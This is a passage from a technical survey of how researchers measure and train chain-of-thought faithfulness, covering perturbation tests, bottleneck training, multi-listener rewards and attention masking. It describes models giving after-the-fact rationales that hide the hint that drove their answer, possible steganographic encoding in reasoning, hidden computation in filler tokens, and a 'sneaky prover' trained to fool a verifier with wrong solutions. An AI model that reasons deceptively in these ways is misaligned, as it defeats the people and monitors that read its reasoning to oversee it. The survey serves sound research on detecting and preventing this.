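# Training language models so their answers depend on their stated reasoning

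## What it means for an answer to depend on stated reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. Models do better on many multi-step problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers, and increasingly other models that serve as monitors, also read the chain of thought to find out why a model answered as it did.

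The second use only works if the reasoning is connected to the answer. A model can write a plausible derivation and then give an answer that the derivation did not produce. Faithfulness usually means the degree to which stated reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Many of the training methods proposed to raise faithfulness try to make the answer depend on the reasoning, so this section first explains what that dependence would be and how it could be measured.

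### Two paths from prompt to answer

Call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. A model that reasons first and answers second generates them with probability

p(C, A | P) = p(C | P) × p(A | P, C),

a factorisation that *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) sets out in slightly different letters. The last term conditions on P as well as on C. The prompt does not go away once the reasoning is finished. It stays in the model's context, and the attention layers, through which each new token draws on earlier ones, can reach the question, the reasoning or both. So the prompt has two routes to the answer:

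```
prompt (P) ───► reasoning (C) ───► answer (A)
    │                                  ▲
    └──────────── shortcut ────────────┘
```

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the information that matters for the answer passes through the stated reasoning, rather than going directly from the question to the answer. The direct route can be harmless. A model that knows the capital of France hardly needs written reasoning to name it. But when the answer depends mainly on the direct route, the stated reasoning explains little about how the model reached it.

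Such shortcuts are common. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) sorts pairs of models and tasks by the causal links between prompt, reasoning and answer. In a "causal chain", the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning. In a "common cause", the prompt affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. In a "full connection", the prompt affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning. A significant portion of the pairs fell under common cause or full connection, both of which include the shortcut from prompt to answer.

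The diagram omits that the answer draws on the network's internal states at the reasoning tokens as well as on the words themselves. The model computed those states while attending to the prompt. *CASE* (2026) notes that one method, which cuts attention from the answer to the prompt, removes the direct path but leaves any prompt information already in the reasoning states.

### Dependence and disclosure

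Faithfulness can mean dependence, where the answer would change if the reasoning changed, or disclosure, where the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer.

Suppose a model normally answers (D) to a multiple-choice question, but then someone adds to the prompt that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B). The model now answers (B), after writing a chain of thought that emphasizes the evidence for (B), skips the evidence for (D), and never mentions the professor. If we paste that chain of thought under the original prompt, without the remark about the professor, the model still tends to answer (B). The answer therefore depends on the stated reasoning, even though that reasoning omits the remark that led the model to (B).

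Conversely, a chain can state the true cause of an answer without affecting the answer. Suppose the chain reads "The professor says (B), and that settles it", and the model answers (B), but it took that answer directly from the prompt and would have given it with the chain deleted.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the first of these patterns. They write x for the plain prompt and x′ for the same prompt with the hint, c and c′ for the chains that the model writes under each, and p for the probability of the hinted option. Then

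direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added to the prompt but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the prompt stays plain but the reasoning is replaced with the reasoning that the hint produced. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for every combination of three small models and three question sets, although the chains under study did not mention the hint. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the three sets for Llama-3-8B, while the direct effect was larger on two for gemma-3-4b. Both paths therefore affected the answers, in proportions that varied by model and task. The study's main weakness is that the language model used to judge whether a chain mentioned the hint had a recall of only 31%, so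 some chains counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava reran two of their other tests on chains without any hint words, and those findings held.

A training method can target either property without targeting the other. The method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) explicitly allows a model to keep deferring to professors after training, as long as its reasoning mentions the deference.

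### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues split the upper route of the diagram into three conditions. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, which means that H(A | C), the entropy of the answer given the reasoning, is low. Entropy measures uncertainty, and it is zero if only one answer is possible and one bit if two are equally likely.

Reasoning C is complete if, once it is known, the prompt P gives almost no further information about the answer A, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much seeing the prompt would reduce the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the reasoning. A positive value indicates a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning.

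Stated reasoning is necessary for an answer if changing the reasoning changes the answer. To establish this, researchers have to alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Reading existing transcripts isn't enough, however many there are.

None of the three properties guarantees another, as some invented examples show. Suppose the prompt is "Add 9 and 5, then multiply by 3", and the whole chain of thought is "9 + 5 = 14". If the model answers 42, but would have answered 45 had the line ended in 15, the reasoning is necessary. It is neither sufficient nor complete, because a reader still needs the factor of 3 from the prompt. Suppose instead that a model computes 42 directly from the prompt and separately writes out a full, correct derivation. The reasoning and answer always agree, so H(A | C) is zero and the prompt adds no further information, which makes the reasoning sufficient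 and complete. But it isn't necessary, because the model would still answer 42 if the derivation were replaced with a different one. If a model answers yes or no by coin flip, its reasoning is only trivially complete, since the prompt adds no information about an answer that depends on neither the prompt nor the reasoning.

When sufficiency and completeness are both computed from the model's own probabilities, perfect sufficiency implies completeness, because I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) can never exceed H(A | C). Jia and colleagues instead measure sufficiency with a separate reference model that reads the chain, so a chain can be sufficient without being complete. For example, the chain may clearly support (D), and the reference model may predict (D) with certainty, while the original model answers (B) because of a hint in the prompt.

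### Tests that alter the reasoning

Jia and colleagues build metrics from attention masks and gradients, but most work relies on perturbation tests, which cut, corrupt, reword or replace the reasoning and record how the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard set in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They ran four such tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight multiple-choice tasks.

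In early answering, the experimenter cuts the chain after each sentence, starting with an empty chain. Each partial chain goes back into the prompt, and the experimenter asks for a final answer and counts how often it matches the answer given after the full chain. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) applies the same procedure to models with a separate thinking phase, by inserting the marker that ends the phase, and calls the resulting series of answers a trajectory. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) records a probability for each answer choice, which gives more detail than the chosen letter alone.

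The following numbers are invented. Two models each write four sentences of reasoning and end on (D).

| Sentences shown | Early decider: probability of (D) | Top answer | Late decider: probability of (D) | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | (D) | 0.20 | (B) |
| 1 | 0.88 | (D) | 0.24 | (B) |
| 2 | 0.90 | (D) | 0.33 | (B) |
| 3 | 0.93 | (D) | 0.71 | (D) |
| 4 | 0.97 | (D) | 0.97 | (D) |

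The early and late deciders end equally sure of their answers, and they could have written the same four sentences. The early decider gives its final answer wherever the chain is cut off, while the late decider gives it only when at least three sentences are shown. Lanham and colleagues plot the share of matches with the final answer against the share of the chain shown. They report the area over that curve, so a higher score means less after-the-fact reasoning. With straight lines between the points, the early decider scores 0 and the late decider scores 0.625.

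Real models sometimes settle on an answer before reasoning and sometimes reach it through reasoning. A forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gave its usual final answer on 67% of questions when forced to answer before any reasoning, and reasoning mostly raised its confidence in the option it already favoured, much as in the left half of the table. But in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), the model had the right answer after one step in fewer than 5% of the trials that it eventually got right. Some decisions are made too early for any cut in the reasoning to detect. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on a network's internal activations, that could sometimes predict whether a model would call a tool before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the probe's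 direction flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on model and benchmark, and the reasoning often rationalised the new choice.

If a model decides on its answer before writing out its reasoning, this removes the main reason to believe that the reasoning describes how it reached the answer. The reasoning may still be accurate, since the model may have followed the same steps internally before writing them down.

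Adding mistakes works on the same principle. A second model rewrites one sentence of the chain so that it contains an error, the original model continues from there, and the experimenter checks whether the final answer moves. One of Lanham and colleagues' questions says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The correct chain multiplies the two and gets 7.2%. With 24% altered to 20%, the model carried on to 6%, which was not among the options, and settled on 4.67% instead of 7.2%. It was plainly using the text. Their scores for both tests, with the model's accuracy, were:

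| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
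| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Reasoning can change an answer without making it more accurate. On LogiQA, it often changed the model's answers but hardly improved them. Dependence on the reasoning was low mostly on tasks that the model could already do without it. The results for model size fit this pattern, since on seven of the eight tasks a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

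*The Last Word Often Wins* documents a problem with corruption tests. A chain usually ends by stating its answer, and a model given a finished chain tends to copy that answer and ignore the earlier steps. An experimenter who corrupts a middle step but leaves the last line intact may conclude that the steps never mattered, even though the model needed them to write that line. Lanham and colleagues' version removes everything after the mistake, so the model can't copy the old answer.

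The filler-token test replaces the whole chain with dots. If accuracy survives, the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation that extra tokens allow, not from what the words said. Lanham and colleagues saw no gain from dots in 2023, but newer models do gain from filler on some tasks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) put the numbers 1 to 100 before the answer and found that many frontier models became more accurate at arithmetic. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the model Kimi K2.5, told not to reason in words, rose from 28.7% to 45.8% on systems of equations in the attempts where it produced 25 counting tokens of its own. The effect seems confined to certain kinds of task, since *Think Fast* (2026) pooled many benchmarks and found almost no effect. Where it does occur, the model is doing useful computation that readers can't see in the text.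 Other researchers use the test to check whether the dots change the answer, which shows whether the answer needed the original chain.

In the paraphrasing test, a second model that cannot see the question rewords the first part of the chain, and the original model continues from the reworded text. Here the answer should stay the same if the chain is faithful. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the exact phrasing encoded hidden information. Lanham and colleagues found almost no drop.

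### Tests that alter the prompt or the weights

Hint tests check whether a model's stated reasoning discloses something that influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced them in 2023, using example questions that biased the model towards an answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model followed the bias but gave some other explanation in its reasoning. In Zaman and Srivastava's version, the experimenter records the model's answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different, randomly chosen option. Only cases where the model switches to the hinted option count, and a judge model checks whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint. On their three small models, at least 80% of these chains did not mention it. The test covers only the influence that the experimenter planted, and a chain can also pass by mentioning a hint that did not drive the answer.

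Simulatability is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict the model's answer to a changed question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too, so the explanation is misleading if the model says they can't. Their score, precision, is the share of predictions that are correct, counting only the changed questions whose answers a reader can infer from the explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%. Some of the correct predictions may have been possible without the explanation, so Hase and Potts have a language model predict in two phases, first from the original answer alone and then with the reasoning as well, and measure the reasoning's contribution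 as the difference in accuracy. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two phases.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object to all tests that edit only the text, because a model can still retrieve from its weights a fact that was removed from its context. Their test splits the chain of thought into sentences and, for one sentence at a time, adjusts the weights until that sentence becomes less probable. They check that the model's answers to 20 other questions mostly stay the same and that its general knowledge survives. Then they ask the original and altered models to answer without reasoning. The hard score is 1 if unlearning any one sentence changes the answer; the soft score is the fall in the probability of the original answer.

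A changed answer is good evidence that the model relied on that knowledge. An unchanged answer is weak evidence that it did not, because the model may have had a second route to the same answer or the unlearning may have missed its target. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the score as a lower bound. Neither model writes any reasoning before answering, so the test compares the text with the knowledge in the weights and gives little evidence about whether the answer depends on the text. Researchers call tests of this kind parametric metrics, and they call tests that alter the text contextual metrics. The two kinds do not always agree, and parametric metrics can take far longer to compute. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), early answering, a contextual metric, took 0.04 seconds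 per question, while unlearning took 20 minutes.

### How models are trained

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make each token of a worked example more probable. It does this by minimising −Σ log p(sₜ | s₍<ₜ₎, x), where x is the prompt and sₜ is the t-th token of the example. If the example contains reasoning followed by an answer, the model learns to produce them in that order.

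Preference training uses pairs of outputs, one better than the other. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the common form, the loss for a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻ is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ a frozen reference copy, σ the logistic function and β a constant that sets how strongly the loss ties π to π₀. It falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻ more than the copy does.

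In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts and a reward scores them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so it can leave the shortcut open. In Jia and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, each prompt includes a professor's guess that is right 75% of the time, so a model that copies the guess and writes unrelated reasoning still gets three quarters of the reward.

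Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one. These outputs often include a rationale, a short written justification for each answer. The student can learn to write good rationales and give good answers without making the answers depend on the rationales, because every training example also includes the question, and the student can learn to answer directly from that.

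## Predicting the answer from the reasoning text alone

Outcome rewards and distillation still allow a model to bypass its stated reasoning, because it can see the question when it answers. The bluntest remedy is to hide the question at that stage. One model reads the prompt and writes a chain of thought, then a second model, or a fresh copy of the first, predicts the answer from that text alone. Researchers call this a bottleneck because anything in the prompt that affects the answer has to pass through the text.

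### What the bottleneck guarantees

Ordinary generation samples the answer from p(A | P, C), while a bottleneck samples it from p(A | C), which removes the lower arrow in the earlier diagram. I(P; A | C) is then exactly zero whatever the two models learn, so the reasoning is complete by construction. The reader also computes its own internal states from the words of the chain, so those states can't carry information from P that the words leave out, as they can with attention masks.

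The guarantee holds only while the question is hidden. If a developer trains a model this way but deploys it with the question in its context, the model could again answer directly from the question without relying on the reasoning, though it might not.

A bottleneck can also be satisfied by text that contains little or no reasoning. The answer can't carry more information about the prompt than the chain does, or I(P; A) ≤ I(P; C), but the answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits, which a single letter in the chain can supply. The writer could settle on (B) while reading the question and write only "The answer is (B)". It could copy the question into the chain and leave the reader to solve it. It could also encode the answer in its choice of words (steganography) while the text still looks like a derivation. The one-sided case for (B) in the professor example satisfies the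 bottleneck too. A bottleneck therefore ensures a form of dependence on the text, but it doesn't by itself make the text disclose what led the writer to the answer.

The idea is older than today's reasoning models. In 2021, Wiegreffe and colleagues studied pipelines in which one model writes a rationale and another predicts the label from the rationale alone. In other systems of the period, the classifier received the question along with the explanation, so it could ignore the explanation. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes one such system, built by Rajani and colleagues in 2019. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues had a model translate the question into code or another formal language, which a solver then ran. The solver receives only the program, so the answer follows from it. The method doesn't explain why the model translated the question as it did,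 and it works only for questions that a model can turn into programs. Some systems that split a question into subquestions similarly answer each subquestion without access to the original question.

### Markovian Transformers

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2025) also hide the question from the answering model but keep the intermediate text in ordinary language. A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its current state, which here is the chain of thought. The results below come from the later version, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 version used a different set-up and had different results. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 69.1% in the best of three runs, and to 58.2% and 62.9% in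 the other two.

For each question P with a known correct answer Y, the model in training writes a chain C. The original, untrained model receives the same question and writes a baseline chain C′. The reward is

R = log π(Y | C) − log π₀(Y | C′),

where π is the trained model's probability for the correct answer after reading only the chain, and π₀ is the original model's. If C gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and C′ gives it 0.1, the reward is log 8, or about 2.1. The second term doesn't depend on the weights in training, so it can't change which chain is best for a given question. It does stop easy questions, where any chain would do, from earning large rewards.

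In the 2025 version the reader was a frozen copy of the original model. In the 2026 version the same weights write the chain and read it, and training adjusts both roles. Writing u for the trained model's probability of producing a chain, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

∇E[R] = E[ R ∇log u(C | P) + ∇log π(Y | C) ].

The first part makes chains that earned a high reward more probable. In practice, Viteri and colleagues rescale the rewards within each batch to have mean zero and variance one. The second part trains the reader to get the right answer from the chains it receives. Training the reader raised average accuracy, but it removes the safeguard of a frozen reader, which can only use what it already understood. A writer and reader that learn together could drift into a private code.

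To discourage such drift, Viteri and colleagues penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained and original models. The penalty adds to the loss

0.1 × E[ log u(C | P) − log u₀(C | P) ],

where u₀ is the original model's probability of writing the same chain. It grows as the trained model writes text that the original would have found unlikely, so a strange code is expensive and normal prose is cheap. But "The answer is 108" is normal prose, and so is a tidy derivation written after the fact.

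The other constraint is a cap on the length of the chain. If the chain is shorter than the text the reader has to predict, the writer can't put all of that text in the chain. Viteri and colleagues meet this condition only in a Wikipedia task, where the model reads 200 tokens, writes 50 and must predict the next 100. On the question-answering tasks, the cap is 50 to 150 tokens and the answer is a letter or a number, so it fits easily. Even on Wikipedia, the model can do the task without anything resembling reasoning. In a sample about cell death, the trained model's chain was mostly an abridged copy of the opening passage, labeled "Compressed text".

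The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows a model that received the same training but could see the question when it answered.

| Task | Cap on chain (tokens) | Untrained (%) | Bottleneck (%) | Question visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 100 | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 50 | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 150 | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
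| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 50 | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 150 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Mean | | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

It is easy to read too much into the large gains over the untrained model, because training partly taught the model to get to the point within the length limit. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it struggled with the format as much as with the questions. In one sample, it used the whole length limit on general advice about how to add numbers, without adding any.

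The comparison with the last column is fairer, and there the bottleneck scores 3.6 points lower on average. On ARC-Challenge, SVAMP and the sums, the differences are within the margins of error. On GSM8K the gap is 6.2 points, but the bottleneck may not be the cause, because a variant that dropped the second part of the gradient reached 62.2% with the question still hidden. The largest gap is on MMLU, at 13.2 points, and even the best bottleneck variant fell well short there, at 62.8%. Exam questions often depend on details of wording in the options, which may not fit in a chain of 150 tokens.

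The method also worked on a second model, Qwen3 4B. Accuracy rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge. The method failed on the sums, where accuracy went from 0% to 0.5%.

To test whether the answers depend on the chains, Viteri and colleagues damaged the chains of both trained models. They deleted text, replaced characters or digits, or cut tokens from the beginning or end, at five levels of severity. On the Wikipedia task, damage lowered the log-probability of the right continuation more for the bottleneck model than for the other model, by 0.24 at the mildest level and 0.98 at the most severe. On the question tasks, the bottleneck model lost 25.0 points more accuracy than the other model on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU. On the sums, it lost 1.5 points less. Both models needed their running totals there, and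 replacing a fifth of the characters eliminated roughly half of each model's correct answers.

Some of this gap follows from the set-up. When most of the chain is removed, the counterpart can still read the question, but the bottleneck model can read only what remains of the chain. The test confirms that the bottleneck model uses the text, but it doesn't show whether training left the model with a lasting tendency to rely on its reasoning. Testing that would require giving both models the same view of the question.

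In the last check, as training went on, Llama's reasoning chains for GSM8K made the correct answer more probable for Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, as well as for Llama itself. GPT-2 is small and old, so it is unlikely to decode a sophisticated hidden message, and its improvement is decent evidence that the chains don't use a code that only Llama can interpret.

### Rewarding text that other models can follow

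Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, bring the other readers into training itself. In their method, ReMUL, a "speaker" model writes a chain and an answer. They cut the chain after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three "listener" models, from the Qwen, Phi and Ministral families, each continue from every cut to an answer of their own. The reward is the number of listener answers that match the speaker's:

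r = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ = a],

where a is the speaker's answer and aᵢⱼ is the answer of listener i from cut j. The maximum is nine. Correctness doesn't enter into it, so a wrong answer that every listener reproduces earns the full reward.

Unlike the reader in a strict bottleneck, the listeners see the question. A listener that can solve the question unaided will agree with a correct speaker whatever the chain contains, so that agreement provides no information about the reasoning. ReMUL adds a cut that hides the end of the chain, where models usually state their answer.

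Training on this reward alone made the models less accurate. Adding a reward for correct answers did not solve the problem, because the two signals interfered and left Qwen3-14B slightly below its starting point on both accuracy and hint disclosure. Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore trained in two stages, first applying the matching reward with GRPO and then fine-tuning on correct answers, with the loss computed only on the answer tokens. They trained on 1,250 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and tested on four other benchmarks. The table gives averages over the four for Qwen3-14B. Hint disclosure is how often the model cited the hint when the hint changed its answer. The last two columns give scores on versions of Lanham and colleagues' tests, where higher scores mean more dependence on the chain.

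| Training | Accuracy (%) | Hint disclosure (%) | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Matching reward only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| ReMUL (both stages) | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

The improvements are small, but they appear on tests of both dependence and disclosure. The early-answering score rose on three of the four benchmarks and slipped from 0.332 to 0.325 on the fourth, a set of murder mysteries. This is the most interesting result, because the reward seems to encourage a lower score. A speaker that stated its conclusion in the first quarter of the chain would give the listeners all they needed, and its early-answering score should then fall. The second stage reversed some of the gain on every measure except accuracy, unsurprisingly, since it trains the model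 to produce the right answer with the question visible.

The choice of training questions also mattered. When Sivakumaran and colleagues trained on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind reached 83.0%, compared with 77.3% after training on the original mix. But hint disclosure fell to 61.3%, below the untrained model's 63.0%.

Earlier work at OpenAI used the second model as a checker. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a small verifier to read a grade-school maths problem and a whole solution, and judge whether the solution was correct. A prompt assigned a larger model, the prover, one of two roles. The prover earned reward when the verifier gave a high score to a correct solution in the helpful role or an incorrect one in the sneaky role. Each new round began with a verifier trained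 on solutions from the earlier provers.

They then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. As a model trained for correctness alone, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. The helpful prover's solutions ended up as easy to check as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. It remained less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute behaved similarly. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that poorly tuned settings caused these two problems.

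Legibility in this sense lets a reader check a solution, but Kirchner and colleagues state that it does not account for how the prover reasoned. Their sneaky prover, which had to reach a wrong answer, learned in the first few rounds to write solutions that the verifier scored as highly as correct ones, and its mistakes became subtler as training went on. A model can therefore write reasoning that convinces a reader even when its prompt has already fixed what kind of conclusion it must reach.

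### If the writer decides first and states the answer

The main objection to bottleneck training is that a writer can choose its answer while reading the question, then put it in the text among steps that played no part in the choice. The reader copies the answer, and the reward is the same as if the steps had produced it.

The trained chains often state their answers. In the 2025 experiments by Viteri and colleagues, up to 90% of chains for the fifteen-number sums contained the correct total, and the share of GSM8K chains that contained the answer rose during training. One GSM8K question says that the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and asks for the difference. The trained model wrote that 120 / 10 = 12 and 120 − 12 = 108, then repeated that the difference was 108 pounds, so a reader could get the answer from the last sentence alone.

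Viteri and colleagues accept that a model could compute its answer first and write the derivation afterwards, and they don't claim full faithfulness. They think the KL penalty and the length cap make this unlikely, but neither does much to prevent a short, plainly worded answer. Their better argument is that some answers are too hard to produce without written steps. This is convincing for sums of fifteen numbers, but much less so for multiple-choice science questions, where a model may be able to answer immediately. The damage tests offer some evidence of this difference. On ARC-Challenge, the bottleneck model lost 43.9 points more than its counterpart when the beginning of the chain was removed, but only 6.9 points more when the end was removed. One explanation is that the model states its choice early in the chain and then justifies it, though the beginning may also be where it restates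 the question.

Could a better score separate a derivation from a bare answer? Hase and colleagues say that an explanation leaks if a second model, the simulator, can predict the first model's answer from the explanation alone. They sort explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups, compute within each group the average of

1[A | P, C] − 1[A | P],

and take the mean of the two averages. Each term is 1 if the simulator predicts the answer from the inputs listed and 0 if it doesn't, so the score measures what the explanation adds to the question. Grouping keeps the leaking explanations, which are usually the majority, from dominating. Explanations by humans leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on the other.

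This adjustment doesn't transfer well to bottlenecks. A bottleneck rewards chains from which a reader can predict the answer without the question, which Hase and colleagues count as leakage. Every successful chain would fall in the leaking group, whether it derived the answer or only stated it. Their own training method does the opposite, penalizing p(A | C). In one case it cut leakage from 85.6% to 75.2%, but only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant. The score also doesn't show whether the answer or the explanation came first. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a model that wrote explanations after seeing its own answer scored 4.3. A similar model that wrote them without seeing its answer scored −15.8, meaning its explanations misled the simulator on balance.

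Using readers from other model families makes it harder for a writer to rely on quirks that only its own family would pick up. When Sivakumaran and colleagues replaced their mixed group of three readers with three copies of the writer, most of the gain in hint disclosure disappeared. On a benchmark of 3,259 logic puzzles, disclosure was 67.3% before training, 68.0% with the copies and 70.1% with the mixed group. Varied readers don't stop the writer from stating the answer outright, since GPT-2 can copy "108" from the reasoning as well as Llama can.

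The most direct response is to remove the stated answer, and ReMUL's cuts come close to doing this. But it is hard to choose a reader of the right strength. If the frog example stopped after "120 / 10 = 12", a weak reader might fail to subtract 12 from 120 even though the reasoning was sound. A strong reader could rebuild the whole problem from the first sentence and solve it without following the steps. ReMUL's listeners are given the question, so they don't need to rebuild it.

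## Blocking the path from prompt to answer inside one model

A bottleneck hides the whole question from the model that reads the reasoning, including details that didn't fit in the chain. A developer can instead use one model and one context, and block the answer tokens from attending to the prompt while still letting the reasoning tokens attend to it.

That connection is attention. At each layer, the network computes a score zᵢⱼ between the token at position i and every earlier position j. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the token receives a weighted mix of what the network has computed at those positions. Setting zᵢⱼ to −∞ makes the weight zero, so position i gets nothing directly from position j. An attention mask that does this for every answer token i and every prompt token j removes the lower arrow in the earlier diagram.

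Developers can apply the mask during training, when the model is used, or both. If they apply it only during training, any benefit depends on the habits the model has learned. Applying it during use covers every answer, but a model that never trained with the mask may answer less accurately.

### Four changes to the training update

During training, once a reward has scored the model's attempts, GRPO recomputes the probability of every token in them and adjusts the weights. Jia and colleagues change only this update, in one of four ways. The model can therefore always attend to the prompt while writing.

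When the program recomputes the probabilities, the update mask sets the attention score zᵢⱼ to −∞ for every answer token i and prompt token j. The model wrote its answer with the prompt visible, but the update treats the answer as if it had come from the reasoning alone. The drawback is that the recomputed probabilities come from a different calculation than the one that produced the attempt.

The gradient mask avoids this by replacing each score with

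z̃ᵢⱼ = sg(Gᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ) + (1 − Gᵢⱼ) zᵢⱼ,

where Gᵢⱼ is 1 for links from answer to prompt and 0 for all others. The stop-gradient operator sg keeps a value as it is but treats it as a constant when the program works out how to change the weights. The model's predictions stay the same, and the update can't directly reinforce those links.

CoT Gradient works on token positions instead of links. Most of a network's weights sit in linear layers, which multiply an input h by a weight matrix W and add a constant b. CoT Gradient rewrites each layer's output as

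(h ⊙ m) W + (h ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b,

where m is 1 at reasoning tokens and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The output is again the same, but only the computation at reasoning tokens can change W. The answer still matters to the update, because its gradient flows back through attention to the reasoning tokens.

The fourth method, FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training), makes the prompt less dependable. It computes the small disturbance to the prompt's internal states that most increases the training loss L,

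δ = ε · sign(∇L),

adds it to those states, and trains on the result. A model that reads its answer straight from the prompt should suffer more from this than one that relies on its reasoning.

The methods need very different amounts of computational resources. Below, s is the length of the sequence, p the length of the prompt, n the number of attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights), L the number of layers, d the width of the internal states, and ℓ the layer where FACT adds its disturbance.

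| Method | Extra computation grows with | Extra memory grows with | Works with FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | s² n L | s² n L | No |
| Gradient mask | s² n L | s² n L | No |
| CoT Gradient | s d² L | s d L | Yes |
| FACT | (L − ℓ) s d² | p d | Yes |

The two masks need the full s × s table of attention scores, which the widely used FlashAttention software does not store. With the length limits Jia and colleagues set for arithmetic, the table has about a million entries per head and layer. With their limits for general maths, where a response can run to 10,000 tokens, it has about 120 million, and they could not run either mask.

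### Measuring what the answer draws on

To check whether training has changed the route, Jia and colleagues take a finished prompt, chain and answer and compute

gₜ = ‖∂L_A / ∂eₜ‖,

where L_A is the loss on the answer and eₜ is the embedding of token t, the vector that represents it at the network's input. A large gₜ means that a tiny change to that token would noticeably affect the probability of the answer. Their measure of the shortcut, Grad-DE, is the prompt's share of the total,

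Grad-DE = Σ(t in P) gₜ / Σ(all t) gₜ,

and Grad-Nec is the same fraction with the reasoning tokens on top. Neither needs a planted hint.

The more obvious measure would be to mask the prompt and see how far the answer's distribution moves:

KL-DE = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ).

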